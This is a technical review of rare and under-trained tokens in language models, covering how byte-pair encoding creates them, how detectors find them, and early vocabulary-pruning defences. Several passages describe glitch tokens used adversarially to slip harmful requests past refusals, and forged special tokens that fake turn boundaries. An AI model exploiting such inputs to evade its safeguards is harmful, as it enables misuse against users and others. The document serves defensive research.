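# Defences against rare-token adversarial inputs to language models

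## What rare tokens are and how they go wrong

A large language model receives text as a list of ID numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, produces this list by cutting the text into tokens (words, parts of words, sometimes single bytes), each with its own ID. The set of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed once training begins, and it usually includes some tokens that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. Text containing one of these tokens can make the model misread a word, produce garbage or answer a request that it would normally refuse. This can happen by accident, but a rare-token adversarial input is text that someone has written to cause it. Developers can remove such tokens from the vocabulary, filter them from inputs, re-encode text to avoid them, repair the model's response to them, or train the model on them until it handles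 them normally.

### From text to tokens to output

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how a model predicts the next token with the unfinished sentence "Jack is a boy, Jane is a". The tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens and looks up the ID of each. Each ID selects one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of learned numbers (5,120 of them in Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba). The model's layers combine and transform the embeddings, and the last layer produces a score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are converted into the probability that each entry comes next. Here "girl" has the highest probability, and the tokenizer turns its ID back into letters.

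A language model receives each token as a number, without its spelling. Anything it can do with the letters of "girl" it has learned indirectly, from the text that surrounded the token in training. A token that never appeared in training has an arbitrary vector.

Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair. Suppose the whole training text is the word "than" ten times, "that" six times and "hat" three times. The most common pair is h followed by a (19 occurrences), so the first merge rule joins them into "ha". The next three rules join t and "ha" into "tha" (16), "tha" and n into "than" (10), and "tha" and t into "that" (6). The vocabulary now has eight entries, four letters and four merged units. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same merge rules in the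 same order.

BPE created the token "tha" as an intermediate step in building "than" and "that". The token keeps its ID, but it never appears in the encoded text because every "tha" has been merged into one of those two words. A model could train on all of that text without the token ever occurring, and then receive it as input when a user mistypes "than".

### Why vocabulary and training data disagree

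Leftover tokens of this kind arise even when the tokenizer and model are trained on the same text, but the problem is worse when the texts differ. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that developers normally train the tokenizer separately, on a smaller dataset that should resemble the model's training data but often doesn't. If a string is common in the tokenizer's data but rare in the model's, it gets its own token, but the model gets little training on that token.

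Land and Bartolo's survey of open models contains something close to a controlled comparison. The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B trained its tokenizer on the same dataset as the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in the model. OLMo reuses that tokenizer with different training data, and there they confirmed 178. The same string can be harmless in one model and broken in another, so it makes little sense to call a string a bad token without naming the model. " SolidGoldMagikarp", the most famous of these tokens, is in the GPT-2 vocabulary. It did not turn up as under-trained in GPT-2, but it did in GPT-J and Phi-2, two later models that borrowed the vocabulary.

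Cleaning can also make the tokenizer's training data differ from the model's. If a developer trains the tokenizer on raw web text and then removes the spam before training the model, the vocabulary will contain tokens for spam that is missing from the model's training data. A commenter on the forum post *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* suspects that this happened with GPT-4o, whose Chinese tokens include a lot of spam, though this is an outsider's guess.

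BPE counts occurrences wherever they come from, so a single odd file can be enough to add a token to the vocabulary. The makers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, published their tokenizer's training data, which let Land and Bartolo trace several very long tokens to one document that repeats an enormous variable name to show how long Java allows names to be. Other tokens came from a file of solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect, including Swiss German. Developers seldom catch such artefacts, according to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), and once in the vocabulary they stay there through training and deployment.

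### The kinds of troublesome entry

Merge fragments are tokens like "tha" in the toy example. GPT-2 has a token for " TheNitrome" because BPE created it as a step in building " TheNitromeFan", a username. Fragments are hard to remove because healthy tokens may depend on them. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that Qwen3.8-27B handles "Infrastructure" well but fails on "rastructure", a fragment used to build "Infrastructure".

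Usernames, web boilerplate and program identifiers make up another large group. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior* (Willison, June 2023) describes how GPT-4, told to repeat the string " davidjl", returned things like "jndl" or "jspb". The string probably comes from the username of a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. The name was repeated often enough to become a token, but the posts are of little use for training a model. *From Where Words Come* (2026) attributes 44 per cent of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a code model, to variable names and pieces of them.

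UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, stores a character in one to four bytes, and byte-level BPE can produce tokens that hold only part of a character. It also keeps a token for each single byte as a fallback for characters that have no token of their own. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, checked four current open models and found that only 13 of the single-byte tokens were still at their initial values, the 13 that can never occur in valid UTF-8. They estimate that a typical non-ASCII byte would appear around 700 million times in a training run of 36 trillion tokens. Longer partial sequences, which BPE creates as intermediate steps in building a character, are a more plausible source of problems than single bytes.

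Some vocabulary entries are unreachable because no text ever encodes to their IDs. Land and Bartolo found that over 1,400 manually added emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models were unreachable. Unreachable entries waste space, but a person who can only type text cannot trigger them.

Special tokens pose a different problem. Developers add them by hand to mark structure, such as the start of a user's turn or the end of a document. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card describes a tokenizer that extends GPT-4o's with tokens for a chat format. Some special tokens are unused placeholders that were never trained. Others are dangerous because they are well trained. If ordinary text can produce one, anyone who writes a prompt or a web page can forge a boundary that the model has been trained to follow. This can happen through misconfiguration. StarCoder2's vocabulary lacks one byte that can appear in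 valid text, and its tokenizer replaced that byte with the end-of-document token.

### What an untrained embedding does to the model

In most models the embedding table for inputs is separate from the one that scores outputs, and rare tokens go wrong differently in each.

On the input side, a training step adjusts the embedding $e_i$ of token $i$ only if the token occurs in that batch of text. Otherwise the one thing that can change it is weight decay, a routine shrinking of the model's weights. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, each step without the token gives

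$$e_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,e_i ,$$

so after $n$ such steps the vector has shrunk by a factor of $(1-\eta\lambda)^n$. If the developers leave embeddings out of weight decay, the vector stays at its random starting value. Neither outcome contains any information about the string. Zhang and colleagues' measurements give a sense of the gap: in Qwen3.8-27B, rows that no text can select have a typical length of 0.23, against 0.93 for ordinary tokens, and in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash the figures are 0.02 and 1.60.

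Training updates every token's output embedding at every step. If $h$ is the last layer's output vector and $u_i$ is the output embedding of token $i$, the token's score is $h \cdot u_i$, and the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to $u_i$ is $(p_i - y_i)\,h$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to the token and $y_i$ is 1 if it was the correct next token and 0 if not. If a token is never correct, $y_i$ is always 0, so each step pushes $u_i$ a little further away from $h$. Land and Bartolo note that untrained tokens therefore all drift in a similar direction, and the model can reliably give them very low scores.

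Models reliably fail when asked to repeat a string containing a rare token because they do not recognise the token in the input and have learned never to output it.

It is less clear what happens in between. The layers learned to process the vectors of trained tokens, and nothing in training constrained what they do with a vector near zero or in a random direction. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared normal tokens with glitch tokens, which make a model fail simple tests, and found clear differences in attention patterns and middle-layer activity. This finding fits the account above but doesn't explain why one token yields an insult and another a recipe.

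Glitch tokens and under-trained tokens are also different categories. Li and colleagues call a token a glitch token if the model fails any of three tests: repeating it, spelling it, or counting its characters. By that standard, 12 to 20 per cent of the vocabulary fails in the ten models Tang and colleagues examined, whereas Land and Bartolo's stricter check typically finds severe under-training in 0.1 to 1 per cent. A defence that covers only the severely under-trained tokens may therefore miss most glitch tokens.

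### Gibberish strings, backdoors and strange characters

Three other kinds of input often get mixed up with rare tokens.

Optimised gibberish strings come from an automated search for a sequence that pushes a model towards a chosen output. The tokens in them can all be common, even though nobody would write the combination. The search may also pick rare tokens if they help, and it seems they sometimes do, since several of the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo list for Llama 2 had already appeared in earlier work on steering model outputs.

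Unlike an under-trained token, a backdoor trigger is something the model has learned well. An attacker with access to the training data pairs a word with a particular behaviour, choosing one that is rare in everyday use so that nobody triggers the behaviour by chance. The attacker might choose an under-trained vocabulary entry, because clean training data contains almost nothing to dilute the association. Ordinary glitch tokens, however, result from too little training rather than tampering.

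Look-alike and invisible characters, such as a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one or a character with no width, change how text is encoded without changing how it looks to a human reader. They usually break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Given Zhang and colleagues' findings on fallback bytes, most of these pieces will be well trained, and only their order will be unusual. One exception is Command R, whose vocabulary contains tokens built from the English flag emoji and the invisible "tag" characters that follow it. Land and Bartolo traced these tokens to a conversion step in a tool for parsing Wikipedia.

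### From SolidGoldMagikarp to current models

Interest in the subject began in 2023, when Rumbelow and Watkins reported on the forum LessWrong that GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behaved bizarrely when given certain strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". The usual explanation, which Miyashita (2026) still gives in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, is a mismatch between the data used to build the tokenizer and the data used to train the model. Hobbyists later looked for the strings' origins. *Glitch Token Catalog* reports a search of a recreation of GPT-2's training data that found a source for every unidentified token on an earlier list except two strings of question marks and hyphens.

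Changing the tokenizer removes the old problem strings but introduces new ones. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled one set of tokens, and that GPT-4o, with a new and larger vocabulary, had its own set, including phrases from Chinese advertisements. GPT-5 kept that vocabulary. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), Finke reports asking GPT-5 in September 2025 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and getting back a Malayalam word for "people". Miyashita used the weights of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B to recover a Chinese token that was already notorious among users in East Asia.

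Finke also reports that many of the oddest tokens in gpt-oss have unusually long embeddings, even though weight decay should have made them short. Finke suspects that some of these tokens appeared a few times in the training data. A commenter replied that too many things affect an embedding's length for it to prove much.

The evidence for the newest closed models is weaker than it looks. Tang and colleagues say the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite a report for each. The GPT-6 report is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an endless repetition loop, which rare tokens can cause, but so can many other things. The Claude Opus 5 report, Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), describes the model writing the rest of the user's message when that message is short and reads like the opening of something longer. Hruss suggests that the model treats the prompt as incomplete.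 *I sent Claude Opus 5…* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things based on 649 test messages, relays much the same idea about a related trigger. This looks like an error about whose turn it is, and neither account involves a rare token.

The firm evidence for 2026 comes from open models, where researchers can test every token. Tang and colleagues did so for several models, including Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7, and found thousands of failures in each.

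### Accident and attack

Most people who hit a glitch token won't know it. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome". When asked about "fort awesome", with a space, the model correctly describes an icon library for web pages. Without the space, the string is a single glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts. The answer is fluent and gives the user no hint that it is wrong. Li and colleagues found a similar case with an older OpenAI model, which correctly identified the game studio when asked about "The Nitrome" but talked about curry when asked about "TheNitrome".

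Names like these turn up in databases and source code, where a program may act on the model's answer before a person sees it. Tang and colleagues tested samples of 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and measured 39.5 per cent accuracy at copying text verbatim and 52.6 per cent at completing code identifiers. These tokens were already known to fail simpler tests, so the figures measure accuracy when a glitch token is present, not how often users meet one.

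Attackers can exploit the same weakness deliberately. An attacker may only want to break an application by making its output useless. Land and Bartolo raise the more serious worry that an untrained token could push the model outside the range of inputs on which it learned to refuse, and so help a harmful request get through. Tang and colleagues recorded unsafe answers to 23.4 per cent of harmful requests with glitch tokens inserted. People other than the user can also attack, because an AI agent that fetches web pages or reads documents takes in whatever strings their writers put there.

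Accidental failures follow the distribution of ordinary text, so a fix for the tokens that occur in product names and code removes most of the harm they cause, but an attacker will search for whatever the fix missed.

### What a defence is judged on

The usual measure of how well a defence prevents accidents is the fix rate, the share of glitch tokens that pass the tests after the repair. For attacks, it is the fall in the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended behaviour. A high fix rate does not guarantee a lower attack success rate, because a model may learn to spell a token and still answer badly when it appears in a harmful request.

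It also has to leave normal inputs alone. The regression rate is the share of previously normal tokens that fail after the repair, and small values of it do more damage than one would think. If a fraction $g$ of the vocabulary is glitchy, the fix rate is $f$ and the regression rate is $r$, the glitchy fraction afterwards is

$$g' = g(1-f) + (1-g)\,r .$$

If $g$ is 15 per cent, roughly the average in Tang and colleagues' ten models, a defence that fixes half of all glitch tokens gains nothing if it breaks 9 per cent of the normal ones. If $g$ is half a per cent, closer to Land and Bartolo's count, breaking a quarter of one per cent cancels the gain. This comparison still favours the defence, because it counts every token once, although people use normal tokens far more often than glitch tokens. Scores on general exams in mathematics, knowledge and coding help catch damage that single-token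 tests miss.

A defence can add delay to each request, take computing time to prepare, and need redoing whenever the model changes. Some defences also require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an interface can filter what it sends but cannot edit the embeddings.

The last case is an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs inputs against it. Researchers usually test a repair on a fixed list of tokens, which is a fair test for accidental failures. But an adaptive attacker can read the list and choose a token that isn't on it, or use an unusual sequence of common tokens instead.

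## How under-trained tokens are found

Most of the defences need a list of under-trained tokens, and each model needs its own. The obvious method is to count how often each token occurs in the training data and list the rarest. Few developers publish that data, so researchers either look in the model's weights for signs that a token was rare in training or test how the model behaves.

Testing every token works but is slow. Li and colleagues needed roughly four to eleven hours per model, for models with no more than 13 billion parameters. Most detectors save time by ranking the vocabulary with a signal that is quick to compute and running the slow test only on tokens near the top. Miyashita recounts one such signal: the tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins reported in 2023 clustered near the centre of the embedding space. Later papers most often reuse or compare themselves with Land and Bartolo's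 procedure, which checks the tokenizer, ranks the tokens by their embeddings, and then prompts the model with the most suspicious ones.

### Checking the tokenizer

The first check uses only the tokenizer, not the model. A program decodes each token ID into a string and encodes the string again. If a different ID comes back, the token is unreachable. This takes very little computing and catches configuration errors well. Land and Bartolo found that Gemma's tokenizer was splitting up its own special tokens for HTML tags, and the Gemma team released a fix.

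The check cannot find merge fragments. The token "tha" from the toy vocabulary passes because the string "tha" on its own encodes to exactly that ID, even though the model was never trained on the token.

Land and Bartolo exclude unreachable tokens and tokens that hold only part of a character from their counts of under-trained tokens, because neither kind can be put into a test prompt as ordinary text.

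### Reading rarity from the weights

The next step ranks the remaining tokens by how untrained their embeddings look. The right measure depends on whether the model has one embedding table or two.

Most models are untied, meaning that they have separate tables for input and output. The input row of an unseen token shrinks or stays at its starting value, which is usually small, so the length of the row is a good indicator:

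$$L_2(E_{\text{in}})_i = \lVert E_{\text{in},i} \rVert .$$

The shorter the row, the less the model has probably seen of the token.

A tied model uses one table for both jobs, and length stops being reliable. Its rows also score outputs, so the row of an unseen token doesn't fade away but drifts in the direction that all unseen tokens share. Land and Bartolo take $n$ tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ that they know are unused, average their output embeddings,

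$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{E_{\text{out},r_1} + \dots + E_{\text{out},r_n}}{n} ,$$

and compute the cosine distance between that average and every row of the table:

$$C(E_{\text{out}}, u_{\text{ref}})_i = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{out},i} \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert E_{\text{out},i} \rVert \, \lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert} .$$

The distance is 0 for a row that points the same way as the average, 1 for a row at right angles to it and 2 for a row that points the opposite way.

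Suppose a tied model has two-number embeddings, and two placeholder tokens that never occurred in training have the rows (−2, −4) and (−4, −4). Their average is (−3, −4), which has length 5. A suspicious token at (−4, −3) and a common word at (4, −3) also have length 5, so their lengths don't distinguish them. The suspicious token's dot product with the average is 12 + 12 = 24, so its cosine distance from the average is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. The common word's dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so its distance is 1. The suspicious token is closer to the average and therefore ranks first on the list of suspects. An untied model would not need placeholders. If two tokens had the input rows (0.03, 0.04) and (0.6, 0.8), the lengths would be 0.05 and 1, and the token with the shorter row would be the suspect.

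Reference tokens are usually easy to find. *From Where Words Come* uses a different source for each of three code models: reserved "unused" entries in CodeGemma, spare rows beyond the end of the vocabulary in Qwen 2.5 Coder, and a documented set of unused tokens in StarCoder2. Tokens for bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8 also work. Developers training a new model can add their own reference tokens. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on designing multilingual tokenizers, did this with dummy tokens in a small tied Llama model and treated their nearest neighbours as likely glitch tokens. Someone still has to pick the references by hand, so the method isn't fully automatic for tied models.

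The length measure depends on how the developers applied weight decay, which they often don't document. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use output embeddings for that model instead. They also tried more complex versions of the distance measure that first remove what all the embeddings have in common, but these gave no consistent improvement.

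An odd pattern in the weights can also indicate over-exposure during training. Miyashita found clusters of ethically troubling vocabulary along the strongest directions of the output table in Qwen2.5-1.5B and takes this as a sign that the model saw those strings too often.

### Confirming the suspects

The ranking has no natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo test the top 2 per cent of tokens by prompting the model with them. They use three prompts, each written so that repeating the token is almost the only sensible continuation if the token is normal. One describes a device that echoes its input and gives about twenty identical examples. Another asks what the string means, after an example in which the answer starts by quoting the word. The third repeats the string over and over. The model generates three tokens for each prompt. Land and Bartolo count a candidate as confirmed under-trained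 if its probability stays below 1 per cent throughout.

This standard is demanding. A model that gives a token a 5 per cent chance after twenty examples plainly has trouble with it, yet the token would not be listed. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some of the tokens they reject can still cause errors. The test can also wrongly list tokens that the model has learned. A start-of-text marker appears only in inputs, so a model may never produce it, however well it has learned it. A model with a strong bias towards English may translate a foreign string instead of copying it.

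The best evidence for the procedure comes from OLMo, because its developers could supply counts of how often each token occurred in training. The embedding measures tracked those counts closely, for common tokens as well as rare ones. Land and Bartolo then ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. When they tested only the top 993 candidates, about 2 per cent of the tokens, they confirmed 175 of the 191, or 92 per cent. The choice of measure made little difference, since they confirmed between 175 and 179 tokens with each of the five they tried on this model, a range that includes the 178 in their survey.

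The cut-off suits OLMo because few of its tokens are bad. In Qwen1.5 32B, an older Alibaba model, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates (83 per cent) failed, so there are almost certainly more bad tokens just below the cut-off.

### Clusters, activations and uncertainty

Other researchers have looked for better signals than a row's length or direction. Li and colleagues noticed that glitch tokens tend to sit close together in embedding space and built a detector, GlitchHunter, on that observation. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and gives closer pairs stronger links. The weight of a link from token $i$ to token $j$ is

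$$W_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two embeddings, $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its closest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ adjusts for how crowded the area around $i$ is. A clustering algorithm called Leiden cuts this network into dense groups. GlitchHunter tests 5 per cent of the tokens in each group, drops the groups where it finds no glitch tokens, and clusters what remains again, until nothing more drops out. (The published pseudocode keeps every group whose share of glitch tokens is at least zero, which is all of them, so the working version presumably requires more than zero.)

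GlitchHunter took between 41 minutes and about two hours per model. Li and colleagues report that 99 per cent of the tokens it flagged were real glitch tokens, and that it found 63 per cent of the glitch tokens in the eight models they tested.

GlitchProber, from Zhang and colleagues, uses the model's internal activity to find glitch tokens. It prompts the model to repeat each token in a random tenth of the vocabulary and labels the token normal or glitchy by the model's output. It also records attention patterns and other values from some of the later layers (layers 19 to 28 of 32 in Llama 2 7B) as the model reads each prompt. It compresses these recordings to 75 numbers per token and trains a simple classifier, a support vector machine, to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then sorts the rest of the vocabulary, and the tokens it flags are listed only if they also fail the repetition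 test.

GlitchProber is quick because classifying a token takes one pass through the model, whereas generating a full answer takes about twenty. On five models it averaged around an hour and a half, against 27 hours for exhaustive testing. Its 100 per cent precision was guaranteed, because its final check is the same test that defines a glitch token. The classifier is fairly weak without this check. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.86 to 0.52. GlitchProber found 64 per cent of the glitch tokens, while GlitchHunter found 27 per cent on the same five models, far below the 63 per cent that Li and colleagues had reported for it.

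Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write. They ask the model to repeat a token $t$, start the answer for it, and measure the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid h(t)) \log p(v \mid h(t)) ,$$

where $h(t)$ is the prompt and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the model puts all its probability on one token, the entropy is 0. If it spreads the probability evenly over four, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39.

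Measuring this for every token would be as slow as testing them all, so GlitchMiner estimates it. It starts from one token, the pivot $t_c$, and uses the gradient, which gives the change in entropy for a small change in the pivot's embedding $e_{t_c}$. The estimate for another token with embedding $e_t$ is

$$\hat{H}(t) \approx H(t_c) + \nabla_e H(t_c)^{\top} (e_t - e_{t_c}) .$$

Such an estimate is accurate only near the pivot, so the program considers only the 32 tokens nearest to it. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, makes the one with the highest actual entropy the new pivot, and repeats the process. The starting point made little difference.

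A search for high entropy could miss some glitch tokens, because entropy measures a model's uncertainty and a model can be confidently wrong. A token that the model reliably mistakes for another word would have low entropy. Wu and colleagues show that glitch tokens have higher entropy on average in all ten of their models, but an average doesn't rule out such exceptions.

Wu and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a fair comparison, giving each method the same budget of 2,000 tokens per model and counting how many were glitch tokens. GlitchMiner averaged 980, Land and Bartolo's method 886 and GlitchHunter 83. GlitchMiner's lead over Land and Bartolo's method varied by model. It found 532 against 186 on Llama 2 7B, but 1,839 against 1,893 on Qwen2.5 7B, and on Llama 3.1 8B it was behind for the first 1,000 tokens. The length of an embedding takes almost no computing to obtain, and it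 performs surprisingly well here.

GlitchHunter's result is harder to explain. GlitchHunter produces an unranked set of tokens, and Wu and colleagues define a glitch token more strictly than Li and colleagues do. Those differences probably account for part of the fall in precision from 99 per cent to 4 per cent, but the fall seems too large for them to explain fully. Each of these papers reports that its method outperforms earlier ones, judged by the paper's own definition of a glitch token.

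Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced the most recent detector, GlitchQuiz, in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. It adds more varied prompts to Li and colleagues' three tests, and the paper reports that it outperforms earlier detectors. When the same team needed a full list of glitch tokens for *GlitchPatch*, they ran GlitchQuiz's three tests on every vocabulary entry of ten models, without ranking the tokens. To pass, the model must repeat the string exactly, list its characters in the right order, and give the correct number of characters.

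### How many bad tokens are there?

The answers differ enormously, even for a single family of models.

| Source | What makes a token bad | Llama 2 7B (32,000 entries) | Llama 3 or 3.1 8B (128,256 entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability under 1% in three repetitive prompts, testing the top 2% only | 20 | 556 |
| Wu and colleagues | Fails all three repetition prompts, testing 2,000 tokens only | 532 | 1,164 |
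| Zhang and colleagues | Fails one repetition prompt | 6,425 | – |
| Li and colleagues | Fails repetition, spelling or length | about 2,300 | – |
| Tang and colleagues | Fails repetition | – | 11,733 |
| Tang and colleagues | Fails repetition, spelling or length | – | 22,026 |

Land and Bartolo tested the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, while the others tested versions trained for chat. But a base model and its chat version share a vocabulary and most of their training, so this difference can hardly explain the gap between 20 and 6,425. The figure of 2,300 follows from the recall that Li and colleagues report.

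The wording of the test seems to matter more. Zhang and colleagues used a single repetition prompt and still counted almost three times as many glitch tokens in Llama 2 7B as Li and colleagues did with three separate tests. Li and colleagues had given the model worked examples and begun the answer for it, whereas Zhang and colleagues simply asked. Some of the extra failures are probably answers in an unexpected format. Wu and colleagues worry about exactly this problem, and they call a token a glitch token only if it fails under every one of $m$ differently worded prompts $h_1, \dots, h_m$. Their failure rate is

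$$\text{fail}(t) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{v} P(v \mid h_i(t)) \neq t\right],$$

and it has to equal 1. In their experiments $m$ is 3.

For Llama 3 and 3.1, the largest count is 40 times the smallest. The spelling and length tests, which language models do badly on, explain only part of this gap. Counting only repetition failures leaves 11,733 tokens, which is 9 per cent of the vocabulary and 21 times Land and Bartolo's figure. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a repetition failure. Tang and colleagues count any inexact copy, while Land and Bartolo count a failure only if the model gives the right token a very low probability even after heavy prompting. Land and Bartolo also tested only 2,540 tokens in Llama 3 8B, so they could not have confirmed more than that.

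### Rare tokens or a general weakness?

Some tokens that fail the three tests are not rare. Li and colleagues found that their glitch tokens made up, on average across models, over 2 per cent of all tokens in three popular collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, which is too large a share for all of them to be rare. Their examples include "wurden", an everyday German verb form that Llama 2 13B changed to "werden", and "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 misspelled. Another is an offensive word that GPT-4 refused to repeat, for reasons unrelated to training frequency.

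*GlitchPatch* breaks down the total in a sensitivity analysis. Across the ten models combined, 55 per cent of the glitch tokens fail the repetition test. The models can repeat another 23 per cent but not spell them, and the remaining 22 per cent fail only the length test. That last share ranges from 15 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B to 29 per cent in Mistral 7B.

Tang and colleagues argue that the length failures mostly come from the particular tokens, since at least 80 to 88 per cent of each vocabulary passes the length test and the models can evidently count characters. But tokens differ in difficulty as well as in rarity, and a model that can count four letters may well fail to count fourteen. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) supports this objection. It tested how well models count a given letter within a word and found that the frequency of the word and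 its tokens made no significant difference. Errors rose with the number of letters, and above all with the number of letters that occur more than once. Counting a given letter is slightly different from giving the length of a string, though, and the finding may not extend to tokens that a model has almost never seen. A better test would compare common and rare tokens of the same length.

Tang and colleagues' counts also suggest that failures on the length test alone have more to do with a skill that smaller models lack than with token rarity. The counts include two pairs of models that share a vocabulary but differ in size. From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, the number of tokens that fail repetition drops by 14 per cent, from 11,733 to 10,049, while the number that fail only the length test drops by 56 per cent, from 5,447 to 2,390. The two Gemma 4 models show the same pattern, with drops of 7 and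 51 per cent. If rarity caused the length failures, one would expect them to drop by about as much as the repetition failures. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a larger model may also learn more from a handful of examples. Land and Bartolo's strict count falls with size as well, from 3,161 in the first Gemma 2B to 800 in Gemma 7B.

Other evidence suggests that the length failures are not simply failures to count. When Tang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the same strings encoded as different tokens, the repair worked for 82 per cent of the repetition failures and 85 per cent of the whole list, which includes the length failures. A model that simply couldn't count should not improve when only the encoding changes. However, cutting a string into shorter pieces might make it easier to count whether or not the original token was rare. The test conditions also made counting harder,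 because answers were limited to 64 tokens and the Qwen3.8 model had its reasoning mode switched off.

A vocabulary of Llama 3's size probably contains several hundred to a few thousand tokens that the model has barely learned. The model probably copies several thousand more unreliably, partly because they are rare, and much of the remainder reflects ordinary trouble with spelling and counting. Which list a developer should use depends on the defence. Wrongly listing a healthy token does real damage if the defence deletes or blocks it, but much less if the defence only re-encodes it. An attacker can still use any bad token missing from the list.

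### Models without public weights

Land and Bartolo's embedding measures, GlitchHunter, GlitchProber and GlitchMiner all need a model's weights. The repetition, spelling and length tests need only a way to send prompts and a copy of the vocabulary, which shows the tester which strings are single tokens. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models through the company's paid interface.

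It takes less work to borrow candidates from an open model with the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose vocabulary several open models had reused or extended. For newer OpenAI models, the obvious source is gpt-oss, and *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* used its embeddings to pick a string that GPT-5 failed to repeat.

A list of glitch tokens borrowed from another model is only a starting point. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared about 65 per cent of their glitch tokens, while the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 shared only about a third, despite having identical tokenizers. Tang and colleagues report in the GlitchQuiz paper that glitch tokens can cause unsafe behaviour across different model families and tokenizers, including in commercial systems. These findings are compatible, since some tokens may cause trouble in many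 models even though the full lists differ.

Finding under-trained tokens takes more guesswork if the tokenizer isn't public. Anthropic's developer tools once included a tokenizer for Claude 2, and Land and Bartolo searched it for long tokens that form part of even longer ones, since these are likely to be leftover merge fragments. Some of these tokens caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none worked on the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer. Failures can also reveal where a model came from. Mistral's closed "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fits a leak suggesting that Mistral had built it on Llama 2 70B.

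To test for under-trained tokens, Land and Bartolo asked each model to reformat a short piece of code and copy every string in it exactly. They found that this prompt gave fewer false alarms than others. A failed copy is still weaker evidence than an unusually short embedding, because a refusal or a hidden filter can produce the same result.

Garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses, offers a quick check. Its glitch probe asks a model to repeat strings from a fixed list, using six versions of the request. A faster variant uses 100 strings. Both are off by default. The list includes many of the strings known for causing this problem in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and garak's documentation links to Rumbelow and Watkins's original post. A failure is worth investigating in any model, but a pass means little for a model with a newer tokenizer, which may well split those strings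 into ordinary tokens and have other under-trained tokens that aren't on the list.

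## Removing rare tokens from the vocabulary

A token that isn't in the vocabulary can't cause problems, so removal is the most obvious defence. Developers can build a cleaner vocabulary before training the model, delete tokens or merge rules from a trained model's tokenizer, or leave the tokenizer unchanged and block the model from generating certain tokens. Researchers call all three methods pruning, though the word more often means deleting some of a network's weights to make it smaller.

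### Matching the tokenizer to the training data

The simplest preventive measure is to train the tokenizer on text that resembles the model's training data. Land and Bartolo's survey covers two groups of models that share a tokenizer, and in both groups the number of confirmed under-trained tokens rises when the training data changes. It rises from 67 in GPT-2 XL to 200 in GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer on different data, and from 10 in GPT-NeoX-20B to 178 in OLMo.

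The GPT-NeoX group is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-J. GPT-2 uses one embedding table and GPT-J uses two, so Land and Bartolo had to rank candidate tokens differently in each. GPT-NeoX-20B and OLMo both have two tables. They differ in size, but Pythia 6.7B, a close relative of GPT-NeoX-20B, is about as large as OLMo and has only 14 confirmed tokens.

Differences in text processing, like differences in data, can leave tokens under-trained. Nearly all of GPT-2's tokens for control characters look untrained, including the tab and the carriage return (an invisible line-ending character). This suggests that its developers cleaned the training text in a way they did not apply to later inputs. In Mistral's models, most under-trained tokens are runs of punctuation that end in a carriage return. Land and Bartolo recommend processing text identically when training the tokenizer,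 training the model and running it. They also recommend looking for under-trained tokens after a small test run, while the vocabulary can still change.

Matched data does not get rid of merge fragments. The few bad tokens left in GPT-NeoX-20B include pieces of words such as " affidav".

### Tokenizers that discard their fragments

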